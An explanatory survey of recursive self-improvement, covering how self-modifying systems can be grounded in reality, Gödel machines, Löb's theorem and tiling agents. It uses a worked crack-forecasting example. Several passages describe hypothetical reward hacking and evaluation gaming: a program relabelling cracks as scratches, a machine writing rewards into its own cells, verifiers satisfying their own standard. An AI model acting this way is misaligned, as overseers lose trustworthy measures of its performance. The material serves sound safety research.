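# How a self-improving intelligence's internal models relate to the external world, and how they can be grounded in it

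## What does it mean for a self-improving system to be grounded in reality?

A self-improving system changes its own workings to perform better. To choose among possible changes, it needs a model of the world it acts in, a representation of itself, and a way to score one version against another. If it can rewrite these too, a higher score no longer shows that the new version is more accurate about anything outside the system. Grounding is the correction of a system by information or constraints that its current model did not produce. Questions about whether a self-improving system can do without grounding, and what forms grounding can take, arise in logic, learning theory, the philosophy of science and current AI engineering.

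The idea of a self-improving system predates any machine that could attempt to improve itself. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

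This process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself, including its ability to make further improvements. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes a system that "gets better at getting better". By this standard, a program that acquires more memory runs faster but has not become better at improving itself; it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. Applying a process to itself also does not guarantee continued gains. In his example, an optimizing compiler run on its own source code might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and soon nothing.

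The "self" need not be a single program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure can form the loop together, as long as each cycle adds to the capacity for the next. AI laboratories tend to use a narrower definition. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reserves the term in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged by May 2026, but the essay still says "we are not there yet".

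### Proposing a change and judging it

Good's argument runs together two activities that can come apart: producing a candidate design, and finding out whether it is better than the old one. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, make the separation explicit by writing one round of improvement as an equation, which in simplified notation reads:

$$(\Theta', H', \Phi') = \Phi(\Theta, H, \Phi, D)$$

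A prime marks the version that the round produces. $\Theta$ stands for the learned models, $H$ for the code, prompts and memory around them, $D$ for the store of experience, and $\Phi$ for the improvement procedure. The procedure has stages that propose changes and a verification stage that decides which to keep. Because $\Phi$ is one of its own inputs, the procedure can rewrite itself, including the verification stage.

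Generative models now produce code, proofs and experimental plans in enormous quantity. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue that this moves the bottleneck from producing proposals to judging them. They worry that if one family of models supplies the proposal, the target and the verdict, a rising score may reflect growing agreement inside the system rather than growing competence. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define self-improvement so that "better" always means better according to some evaluator.

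An experiment reported by Anthropic shows how people and AI agents divided research work in April 2026. The company gave the agents an open research problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much they narrowed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97%, although the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, so judging the results still depended on a standard the agents had not made.

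### A program that forecasts cracks

A hypothetical factory program illustrates the remaining terms. The program takes a metal part's alloy, thickness, heat-treatment temperature and expected load, and returns the probability that the part will crack within a year. It may also rewrite its own forecasting code.

The program's *world model* is whatever in it predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, such as how hardening a batch at a higher temperature would change the probability of cracking. This could be an explicit simulation of the metal or a set of numerical weights. Its *self-model* is its representation of its own code, state or future behaviour, for instance an estimate of how its forecasts would change if it deleted a routine. In a 1966 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Marvin Minsky expected a self-improving machine to improve "both itself and its model of itself".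 *Internal consistency* is agreement among the system's own beliefs, outputs and evaluations.

Now suppose the program contains three forecasting routines and scores a rewrite by how closely they agree. This rule has some basis, because disagreement shows that at least one routine is wrong. For one batch, the routines forecast cracking rates of 2%, 5% and 11%. Each rewrite moves every forecast halfway towards their average of 6%, so the score improves, but 20% of these parts crack in service.

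| Rewrites | Routine A | Routine B | Routine C | Widest disagreement | Average forecast | Parts that crack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5% | 11% | 9 points | 6% | 20% |
| 1 | 4% | 5.5% | 8.5% | 4.5 points | 6% | 20% |
| 2 | 5% | 5.75% | 7.25% | 2.25 points | 6% | 20% |
| 10 | 6.00% | 6.00% | 6.00% | 0.01 points | 6% | 20% |

The program improves with every rewrite by its own measure and is almost perfect after ten, but its average forecast has stayed 14 points too low throughout. The rule has also done the most damage to C, which began as the most accurate routine but moved the most because it was furthest from the average. The update doesn't use the actual cracking rate, so every forecast in the table would be the same even if 60% of the parts cracked.

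Now suppose the factory uses a test rig to load 100 of the parts until it is clear which ones fail. It then scores each routine by the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome (1 for a crack, 0 for none). If 20 parts crack, a routine that always forecasts $p$ has an average error of $0.2(1-p)^2 + 0.8p^2$. Routine C's original dissenting forecast of 11% has an error of 0.168, which is lower than the 0.180 for the agreed forecast of 6%.

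Asking the program more often is no substitute for the rig. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) states a theorem for checkers that use randomness: a majority vote over $N$ runs has an error probability of at most $e^{-N/18}$. This holds only if the runs are independent and each run accepts with probability at least two-thirds when it should accept and at most one-third when it should not. Three routines that copy one another are not independent, and a judge with a systematic blind spot does not meet the probability requirements. Lu notes that a learned judge needs a separate justification, which repeated agreement does not supply.

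A column headed "outcomes" does not guarantee grounding either. Suppose the program learns which parts cracked by reading photographs, and it may rewrite the code that reads them. It can then raise its score by forecasting cracks better or by classifying fine cracks as scratches. Zhou and colleagues argue for placing a judge outside the improvement procedure because a verifier that assessed its own changes could learn to satisfy its own standard without becoming any better.

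### Grades of correspondence

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) is an early text on "seed AI", meaning AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. It treats a model's correspondence to the world as a matter of degree and distinguishes four grades of "binding" between a model and reality, each harder to meet than the last.

- A *sensory binding* is a mapping between the contents of the model and features of the world. A number inside the crack program rises and falls with the temperature of the furnace.
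- A *predictive binding* exists when the model correctly predicts future events. The program forecasts which parts will crack, and those parts crack.
- A *decisive binding* exists when the model predicts the effects of several available actions well enough to pick the best. Given three alloys, the program chooses the one that survives.
- A *manipulative binding* exists when the system can describe a desirable future and invent a sequence of actions that leads to it. The program devises a heat treatment nobody had listed, and parts treated that way hold.

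The scale goes beyond sensory binding because a sensory binding alone is easy to claim. An observer with enough freedom in choosing the mapping can match almost any internal quantity to something, and Yudkowsky warns that the match may lie mostly in the observer's mind. Prediction and action leave less room for this. Detailed predictions are also a stronger test, since a forecast of where each crack starts and how far it runs is very unlikely to come true by luck, unlike a single yes-or-no forecast. Yudkowsky holds that beliefs are useful because they are true. He uses usefulness as a test of truth because "it is harder to cheat", but he does not define truth as usefulness.

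A prediction counts toward predictive binding only if the system does not directly control the outcome at the level it predicts. The process may be inside the same machine, so a program that correctly predicts the result of one of its own long calculations has a predictive binding to that calculation. The program that relabels cracks as scratches has no predictive binding to the parts, however well its forecasts match its labels, because it controls the labels. Yudkowsky proposed the scale as theory, without experiments. Its ordering is plausible as a ranking of tests, but it leaves open whether a system could pass the higher ones with a model that is badly wrong somewhere.

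### Three meanings of "complete"

People who ask whether a self-improving system could be complete in itself may mean any of three properties, and a system could have one without the others.

A formal theory is *deductively complete* when, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. A complete theory can still be wrong. Suppose the crack program adopts a ledger that lists a thousand serial numbers, each with the statement "this part will not crack". The ledger never contradicts itself, and it settles every question built from those thousand statements with "and", "or" and "not", but it is wrong about the two hundred parts that later crack.

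A system would have *self-descriptive completeness* if it fully described and predicted itself. Even if the crack program achieved this, and so could predict that it will forecast 6% for the next batch, it could not determine from its self-description alone that 6% is 14 points too low, because that depends on the metal.

*Completeness relative to experience* would mean that the system has drawn out everything its experience supports, which is less than knowing everything. Of the three senses, only this one refers to the system's contact with the world. Zenil and colleagues separate two ways in which a learner can go further. It can search longer or represent its data differently, which exposes consequences already implicit in its evidence, or it can take new measurements, which changes the evidence. The first way is limited by the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem which implies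 that no processing of a body of data can yield more information about its source than the data and the learner's background knowledge already contain. If some of the factory's parts became brittle in an acid bath, and nothing in the program's records varies with the bath, then the program could draw out everything those records support and still miss the cause.

### Running without people

A grounded system is one that the world can correct, which is different from one that people supervise. Zenil and colleagues distinguish operational autonomy (the system needs little human labour) from computational autonomy (it writes its own code and schedules its own searches), and argue that neither requires isolation from evidence. They call this isolation *epistemic closure*, meaning that the loop's evidence, targets and evaluators all come from the system itself. (Philosophers use the same phrase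 for an unrelated principle about the logical consequences of what one knows.) Closure comes in degrees and increases as a system takes over more of what used to check it.

The crack program can show both mismatches. In an empty factory, a robot arm loads parts onto the rig, breaks them and feeds the counts to the program. Those counts can still show that the program is wrong. In another factory, an engineer signs off every rewrite but sees only the program's own agreement score, so the loop is closed even though a person is in it. Game-playing systems resemble the empty factory. A chess program can learn from millions of games against itself because the rules, which it cannot alter, determine who won. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) likewise does not combine autonomy, physical embodiment and recursion into a single score.

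*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a system that comes close to the empty factory, though in simulation. A language model with frozen weights controls a six-axis robot arm by following a text of rules and facts, which the system rewrites during a run with no human edits. Every number in a stored fact must appear in a measurement that the fact cites. The system keeps a rewrite only if it passes at least three more validation trials than the old text and is no less safe. On 99 trials of kinds the system had never practised, the texts from five runs passed 18 to 42 more than the starting text.

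Across the whole study, the arm touched the table seven times during trials of unpractised kinds, each time while following a rewritten text rather than the starting one. The same part of the finger struck each time. It sits 12 mm below the fingertip position that the robot's tools report, and in six of the seven cases the arm had sent the fingertip to a height of exactly 12 mm. Checking every number against a measurement could not prevent this, because the robot had no instrument that registered the part. Yang and Xu conclude that the layer controlling motion must enforce the clearance regardless of the text. Measurements can ground a system only in what its instruments register. The simulator also calls for caution, since it is itself a model, though the robot did not write it. Zhou and colleagues accept physics simulators as a source of physical grounding but note that they reproduce contact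 only approximately.

In all of these cases the evaluator is fixed, whether it is the rig, the rules of chess or the simulator. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed external evaluator "bounded self-refinement", and nearly everything in their survey falls into this category. Similarly, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *MetaRSI / RSI2* that 69% of 45 recent self-improving systems judge their changes against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. Good's argument implies that the evaluator should eventually change too, because a machine that improves at designing machines should also improve at testing them. Once the crack program is allowed to redesign the rig, changes to the rig must be evaluated as well. Zhou and colleagues do this with an external set of tasks that the improvement procedure cannot read, train on or modify. The alternative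 is for the system to establish by its own reasoning that the new evaluator is sound. This is the aim of the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help.

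## Can a self-improving system prove its own changes good from within?

A program can prove that rewriting itself would be an improvement if it starts with axioms about its hardware, its environment and its goal. Schmidhuber (2003) worked out how in *Gödel Machines*. He named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a formal system can contain statements about itself. A Gödel machine can rewrite any of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. However, its proofs are only as reliable as the axioms its designers give it.

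Schmidhuber preferred proof to trial and error for a practical reason. In an open-ended task, the value of a way of behaving is the reward it brings over the rest of the machine's life. Fully testing even one would take the rest of that life, whereas a proof can show in advance whether it is worth adopting.

### The machine and its axioms

The machine runs in discrete cycles, numbered from 1 to $T$, when its life ends. Its state $s$ is a bit string holding everything in its memory: programs, data, a clock, the latest input and the next output. A fixed rule built into the hardware computes each new $s$ from the previous $s$ and the environment's state, $Env$. Software can overwrite almost all of $s$, but only the hardware can change the clock and the input.

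The designers supply a utility function, which the machine tries to maximise. Schmidhuber's standard example is the reward expected over the remaining lifetime:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at cycle $\tau$, and $E_\mu$ is an average over the ways the environment might behave, weighted by a probability distribution $\mu$. The machine does not have to know $\mu$, but the designers specify a set $M$ of distributions that includes $\mu$.

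The initial software has two parts that run side by side. A *solver* deals with the environment, perhaps badly. A *proof searcher* looks for a better program and a proof that it is better. Suppose the factory from the previous section installs its crack-prediction program as the solver. To keep the arithmetic simple, the program now predicts only "crack" or "no crack" for each part, and the test rig reports whether it was right. The machine needs six kinds of axiom.

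| Kind of axiom | What it covers | Example for the crack program |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the state | The instruction pointer goes up by one unless there is a jump |
| Reward | The value of inputs and the cost of actions | A report of a correct prediction is worth 3 |
| Environment | How inputs may depend on past outputs | Between 0% and 100% of parts crack, at a steady rate |
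| Uncertainty | Standard arithmetic, probability theory and rules for handling strings of bits | The probabilities of "crack" and "no crack" add up to 1 |
| Initial state | The contents of memory at the start, software included | Cells 7 to 9 held 010 at cycle 1 |
| Utility | The overall goal | Maximise expected total reward until cycle $T$ |

The hardware and initial-state axioms give the machine a self-model, from which it can deduce what its own code will do. A program can contain its own description without circularity since, as Schmidhuber points out, software can include a routine that prints the software.

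### From a proof to a rewrite

The searcher runs small programs called proof techniques, which build proofs line by line. A technique can add a line only through instructions that fetch an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record an observation of the machine's own memory. This prevents an invalid inference from entering a proof.

Each technique $w$ has an initial probability $P(w)$, which is higher for shorter techniques. In phase $i$ of the search, the machine runs every technique with a probability of at least $2^{-i}$ for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps. A technique with a probability of 1/8 therefore gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. This schedule will find any proof that some technique can produce, and takes at most a constant multiple of that technique's running time. The constant can be enormous. In a language with two instructions, a technique 100 instructions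 long has a probability of $2^{-100}$, so the multiple is on the order of $10^{30}$. Schmidhuber's answer is that the machine can replace the searcher itself as soon as it proves that a faster one is worth having.

The searcher stores a candidate program under the name *switchprog* and tries to prove a *target theorem* about it:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit = 1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit = 0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

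The left side is the utility of setting a bit to 1 at a future cycle $t_1$, which hands control to switchprog. The right side is the utility of leaving the bit at 0, which lets the old software keep running and searching. If the machine finds a proof before $t_1$ has passed, it sets the bit, waits, and runs switchprog, which may overwrite all the old software.

The proof only has to show which utility is larger, so it doesn't have to calculate either one. For example, it may be easy to show that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the few cycles the change takes.

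### Why one proof covers all later rewrites

Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1, the global optimality theorem, assumes a utility function that can be formalised and a consistent set of axioms. Under these assumptions, any rewrite that such a machine makes after proving a target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The machine therefore won't adopt the first small improvement it finds if waiting for a better one would have higher utility.

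The proof is short. Leaving the bit at 0 means continuing the search, so the right side of the inequality includes the value of every rewrite the old software would later find. If waiting for one of those rewrites were better, the target statement would be false, and the searcher could not have proved it.

Suppose the present program can expect a reward of 2,400 over the rest of its life if it is never rewritten. A candidate rewrite deletes the proof searcher to free memory, which raises the expected reward to 2,600. But if the searcher would soon have found a rewrite worth 3,000, switching now would lose that opportunity, so the target statement is false. A more modest rewrite that kept the searcher running might pass, because its expected reward would also include the later gain.

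The same reasoning deals with an apparent regress, in which a system that improves its method of improvement seems to need a higher-level method to judge the change, then a still higher one to judge that method. In a Gödel machine, changes to the solver, the searcher and the code that will judge future changes must all satisfy the same inequality. Both sides of the inequality cover the rest of the machine's life, including the effects of all later rewrites. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the "meta-levels" into one. The proof may then have to show that the new software's own proofs will be trustworthy, which is difficult because of Löb's theorem, a result about what a system can prove about its own proofs.

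A change is "globally optimal" only in comparison with what the machine's own searcher would find in the time it has, as measured by the machine's own utility function. A proof that the change increases utility also doesn't show that the machine can now answer questions it couldn't answer before, which *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats as requiring a separate proof.

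### A consistent machine can prove a harmful change useful

The proof of Theorem 4.1 relies on the consistency of the axioms to conclude that the searcher could not prove the target statement if it were false. Consistency is too weak to support that conclusion. A consistent set of axioms never proves both a statement and its negation, but it can prove a false statement and fail to prove the true one. The previous section's ledger, which listed every part as one that would not crack, was likewise consistent even though it was false.

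The step needs *soundness*, which means that everything the axioms prove is true of the machine and its world. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes a sound proof system when it analyses the Gödel machine as a gate that admits only proven improvements. Consistency depends only on the axioms, but soundness also depends on the chip and the factory.

One of Schmidhuber's examples shows how the two can differ. He assumes that only external inputs can change memory cells 17 and 18. Under a reward axiom, the total reward rises by 3 whenever an input sets them to 11. In the factory, the rig sends 11 after a correct prediction and 00 after a wrong one.

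Now suppose the assumption is part of the hardware axioms and is false. The chip has an instruction that clears a block of scratch memory in a single cycle. According to the axioms, the instruction affects nothing else, but because of a wiring fault it also sets cells 17 and 18 to 00.

The program has time to judge 1,000 more parts and expects to get about 80% of them right, for a reward of 2,400. The searcher finds a rewrite that uses the fast instruction and so has time to judge 1,200 parts. At the same accuracy, this should bring $960 \times 3 = 2{,}880$. Suppose too little time remains to find any other rewrite. The target theorem then follows, and the machine switches to the new code. But the new code runs the faulty instruction in the same cycle that each report arrives, so no reward ever registers.

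| Option | Reward derived from the axioms | Reward on the actual chip |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old program | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Switch to the rewrite | 2,880 | 0 |

Every step of the proof is valid, and the axioms are consistent because they would be true of a chip without the fault. The premises of Theorem 4.1 therefore hold, yet the rewrite has made the machine lose all its reward.

Even with correct hardware axioms, these cells could cause another problem. If software could write to them, the axioms reflected this, and the reward axiom counted 11 from any source, the machine could prove that writing 11 itself in every cycle yields more reward than predicting cracks. That theorem would be true, but soundness guarantees only a real gain in the utility function, which may be a poor measure of what the factory needs.

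Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, identify the externally delivered reward as the design's anchor because the program cannot rewrite it. The program can rewrite the memory that holds its axioms. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also prove, for a closely related class of programs, that no region of the program's own text is permanently safe from modification, so a rule that must hold unconditionally has to be enforced from outside. The factory example shows that the anchor itself depends on the wiring, since an axiom stating that cells 17 and 18 are protected does not protect them.

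### What observation can correct

A Gödel machine takes in information from the world. An instruction called *state2theorem* reads a stretch of memory and adds its contents to the current proof as a timestamped theorem. If the machine calls it at cycle 7,770,000 to read cells 6 to 9, it might obtain the theorem that those cells held 1001 at cycle 7,775,555. The machine uses the 5,555 cycles in between to read the clock and check that reading the cells will not alter them.

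The machine accepts such a theorem without deriving it from anything earlier. Schmidhuber argues that the computation has already shown the theorem to be true, and that running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn its output. Because the state includes inputs, the same instruction lets proofs use test results from the rig. By the definition of grounding used here, those results count as an outside source of correction.

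It works well when the machine is ignorant of something that its axioms leave open. Suppose the environment axioms allow the cracking rate to be either 20% or 90% and give the two equal weight. Predicting "crack" for every part is then the better policy, with an expected accuracy of 55%. The rig now tests ten parts, and two crack. This result is about 830,000 times as probable at a rate of 20% as at 90%:

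$$\frac{0.2^2 \times 0.8^8}{0.9^2 \times 0.1^8} \approx 830{,}000$$

With these readings as theorems, the machine can prove that it should switch to predicting "no crack", which will be right about 80% of the time. Schmidhuber notes that the machine could also prove it worthwhile to rewrite its solver to run experiments and gather more such evidence, if the information is likely to bring more reward than the machine gives up by running the experiments.

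Suppose instead that the designers allowed only 60% and 90%. The same ten results favour 60%, and further testing makes the machine more certain of it. At 60%, predicting "crack" is still the better policy, so the machine keeps predicting it and is wrong about four parts in five. Its observations are all correct, but the true rate is not among the possibilities its axioms allow, and no amount of data can add it.

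The faulty chip leads to a similar misreading. After the rewrite, cells 17 and 18 show 00 after every test. The axioms allow only the rig to change these cells, so they imply that the rig has reported every prediction wrong. If the program were still 80% accurate, the probability of ten wrong predictions in a row would be about one in ten million. If the axioms allow the cracking rate to change over time, the machine will conclude that nearly every part now cracks. It could then prove that predicting "crack" for every part is useful, and the factory would scrap the 80% of its parts that are sound.

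The machine could expose the fault by recording 11 in the cells, running the fast instruction while no input arrives, and reading the cells again. It would then have theorems that the cells held 11 and afterwards 00, and an axiom implying that they did not change. In classical logic, this contradiction implies every statement, including the target theorem for every possible rewrite. Theorem 4.1 would no longer apply, because the axioms and observations together are inconsistent. The machine has an instruction for deleting theorems from a proof to free storage, but it leaves the axioms in place. Schmidhuber allows the machine to rewrite its axioms, but only after it proves from the existing ones that doing so is useful. He expects it to do this to save time, for instance by adding a theorem it has already derived as an axiom.

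He also offers a partial remedy. Physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic machine should attach probabilities to its hardware axioms too. A surprising reading then need not produce a contradiction. If the designers had given a small probability to the fast instruction affecting other cells, the test would raise that probability, and the machine could prove that it should stop using the instruction. Observation could then correct a false assumption about the hardware, but only if the designers had given the fault some probability.

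Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm handles the faulty chip more simply. It lets a learner modify itself, periodically checks the reward collected since each change, and undoes changes that have not been followed by faster reward. Because reward stopped after the rewrite, it would restore the old program without needing any theory of the fault. Schmidhuber regards the Gödel machine as much more powerful in theory, since the older algorithm only measures past usefulness and does not necessarily favour provably optimal changes. The older algorithm could also be misled by a coincidence, and it acts only after the damage. But it keeps or undoes changes based on the reward that followed, whereas the Gödel machine has no step that compares a proved gain with the actual gain.

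### Schmidhuber's replies to objections

One objection to the design is that formal proof may not make sense in an uncertain world. Schmidhuber replies that the designers can include the axioms of probability and have the machine prove theorems about expected reward. Machine learning researchers routinely prove such theorems about unpredictable environments. This is a good answer to the claim that proof requires certainty, but it doesn't help with a possibility that the axioms exclude, such as a cracking rate of 20% when they allow only 60% and 90%.

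He concedes that some useful rewrites have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic, with axioms that a program can list, leaves some true statements unproved. The machine does not make improvements that depend on such statements, or those whose proofs it cannot find with limited time and memory. Moser and colleagues show that a proof system misses infinitely many improvements in a simple setting, where a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A computer could list all the improvements provable in a given system, but it could not list all the true ones, because that would require recognising every old program that scores 0, including those that run forever. If the proof system missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of provable ones would complete it, so the system must miss infinitely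 many.

How much this matters in practice is unclear. Schmidhuber argues that such results concern infinite classes of programs and inputs, while a real machine faces a limited number of events in its limited lifetime. Many valuable rewrites may have easy proofs. In his example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 pm and the shops close at 8.30. The agent can prove that it should set off now without first working out the best route.

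He adds that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". This is right about deduction from fixed axioms. But engineers often adopt a change because it worked in trials, without proof that it will keep working. An engineer who saw the cells clear themselves could also suspect the chip, even if the manual ruled out such a fault. His comparison holds only for a person who never questions the manual.

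Another worry is that the machine might replace its utility function with one that gives huge rewards for nothing. Schmidhuber replies that it would first have to prove the replacement useful according to its present function. If the machine's axioms are sound, that requirement blocks the swap, but it doesn't stop the machine from keeping its utility function and writing a high value into its own reward cells.

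### Attempts to build one

No one has built a complete Gödel machine. *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013) is an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, with a researcher in Schmidhuber's group who was working with MIRI on an implementation. Steunebrink had written Sleight, a system that lets running code inspect and change its own source, variables and record of which routines are in progress. Sleight divides its work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two, so a program on an ordinary desktop computer can stop to inspect itself about 50 million times a second. He considered this self-inspection part of the problem solved.

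The work on proofs was much less advanced. Steunebrink was still trying to encode Sleight's rules for executing code in a program running on Sleight. The machine would need this encoding to reason about its own behaviour. He saw Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also did not know how well automated theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that had limited resources and contained the prover.

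Steunebrink came to doubt the axioms as well. In a profile by the Future of Life Institute, he objects that designers cannot fully describe the environment or foresee where the system will end up. A proof that holds in the setting they specify may therefore not apply in the real one. Even effortless theorem proving would not resolve this objection, because the axioms could still be false. He proposed an alternative called experience-based AI.

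Schlak (2026), in the July *Der Spiegel* article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, reports that the proofs Schmidhuber's design requires are still extremely hard to construct. Schmidhuber nonetheless expects machines to overcome the remaining barriers. He thinks the real leap will come when robots can operate the machines and tools that now need people, and so build more of their own kind.

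Several recent systems are called Gödel machines but don't require proof that a change is an improvement. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a line of work that replaces proof search with a search through an archive of programs, guided by how well each one has performed. The best known of these systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine, ranks versions of a coding agent by their benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues find the same shift from proof to statistical tests in self-improving language models generally.

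Testing can reveal problems that a proof's axioms don't cover, such as a fault in the chip, but only if they affect the behaviour being measured. Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of updates that would each pass a benchmark with a time limit, even though each makes the program worse. In an example with ten tasks, the first program can solve all of them, but too slowly for any to count, so it scores 0. Each update enables the program to solve one more task within the time limit but makes it unable to solve another at all. After five updates, the program's score has risen to 5, but it can solve only five tasks. Occasionally running the benchmark with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

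## What can a system not know or prove about itself?

Before a program rewrites itself, it needs to read its current code, trust the reasoning of the version that will replace it, and predict what that version will do. These kinds of self-knowledge have very different limits. A program can describe its own code completely, but it cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, and it will inevitably get some questions about its own answers wrong.

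### A program that prints itself

A complete self-description seems to lead to a regress, since it would have to include a description of the description, and so on. John von Neumann, a mathematician, faced this problem in the late 1940s when he asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. In his solution, as Zhang and colleagues recount it, the machine has a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates a blueprint without interpreting it, and a controller. The blueprint describes these three modules but not itself. The controller has the copier duplicate the blueprint, has the constructor build three new modules from one copy, and attaches the other copy to them. This avoids the regress because the machine uses the blueprint both as instructions and as an object to copy.

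Programmers use the same method to write *quines*, which are programs that print their own source code. This line of Python is one:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The quoted text is a template for the whole line, with a gap marked `%r`. The last command fills the gap with the template itself in quotation marks, turns `%%` into `%`, and prints the result.

The recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, generalises the method. For any computable rule $f$ that turns every program's text into the text of some program, the theorem guarantees a program $e$ that behaves exactly like $f(e)$. A program can therefore do anything computable with its own text, such as measure it, edit it or run it. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code for up to $T$ steps. They need the limit because a simulation without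 one might never finish, and the theorem covers only rules that always return a result.

Von Neumann also thought that machines must exceed a critical size to build machines at least as complex as themselves, and that smaller ones can only build simpler machines. Zhang and colleagues conjecture a similar threshold for AI, which a system crosses when it can simulate and evaluate its own operation well enough to sustain recursive self-improvement. They find no evidence that current language models have crossed it. This is their assessment of how the models work, not a consequence of Kleene's theorem.

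### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

A program that has its own source code may still not know whether its conclusions are true. If it reasons by proof, whether it can know this depends on the theory its proofs use. Let $T$ be a consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Numbers can encode sentences and proofs, so $T$ can express "$T$ proves $\varphi$", which logicians write as $\Box\varphi$.

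Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that $T$ cannot prove its own consistency. In symbols, it cannot prove $\neg\Box(0=1)$.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is more general. One might expect $T$ to prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ for every sentence $\varphi$, since this only means "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true". But with $\vdash$ standing for "proves", Löb showed:

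$$\text{If } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

So $T$ can vouch for a proof of $\varphi$ only if it can prove $\varphi$ anyway.

To see why, use the quine method to build a sentence $\psi$ equivalent to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". Assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$.

1. Suppose $T$ proves $\psi$. Then it also proves the equivalent statement, "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". It can check its proof of $\psi$ too, so it proves "$T$ proves $\psi$". Together these give a proof of $\varphi$. $T$ can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$.
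2. By the assumption, $T$ therefore proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$.
3. But $\Box\psi \to \varphi$ is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ proves $\psi$. By checking that proof, it also proves $\Box\psi$.
4. From $\Box\psi$ and $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, it proves $\varphi$.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when $\varphi$ is the sentence $0=1$. If $T$ proved its own consistency, it would prove $\Box(0=1) \to 0=1$, and would therefore prove $0=1$.

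$T$ is also limited in what it can express. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of that language. Without such a formula, $T$ can express "everything $T$ proves is true" only for one sentence $\varphi$ at a time, as $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies both theorems to generative models that keep expanding, and concludes that unrestricted self-verification remains unattainable at every stage.

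The problem extends beyond arithmetic to logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard ones become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. One of them, KD45, assumes only that an agent's beliefs are free of contradiction, not that they are true. But the agent also believes this assumption, and by Löb's argument it then believes a contradiction. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency.

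A theory's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence in any case, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is consistent.

### Approving a successor

These theorems become a practical problem for a program that must approve its own replacement. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that build highly similar successors, which build similar successors in turn, like repeating tiles.

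Suppose the factory allows its program to ship a batch of parts only after proving, in theory $T$, that the batch is safe. The program considers handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Many of the batches the successor will ship do not exist yet, so the program needs a general argument:

1. The successor will ship a batch only if $T$ proves that the batch is safe.
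2. If $T$ proves that a batch is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, every batch the successor ships will be safe.

The program can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 2 has the form $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, where $\varphi$ is "this batch is safe". By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this for a given batch only if it already proves that batch safe. The program could therefore complete the argument only if $T$ proved every possible batch safe, including those that will crack. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. It does not depend on the successor's extra speed. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that the agent cannot even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it already uses.

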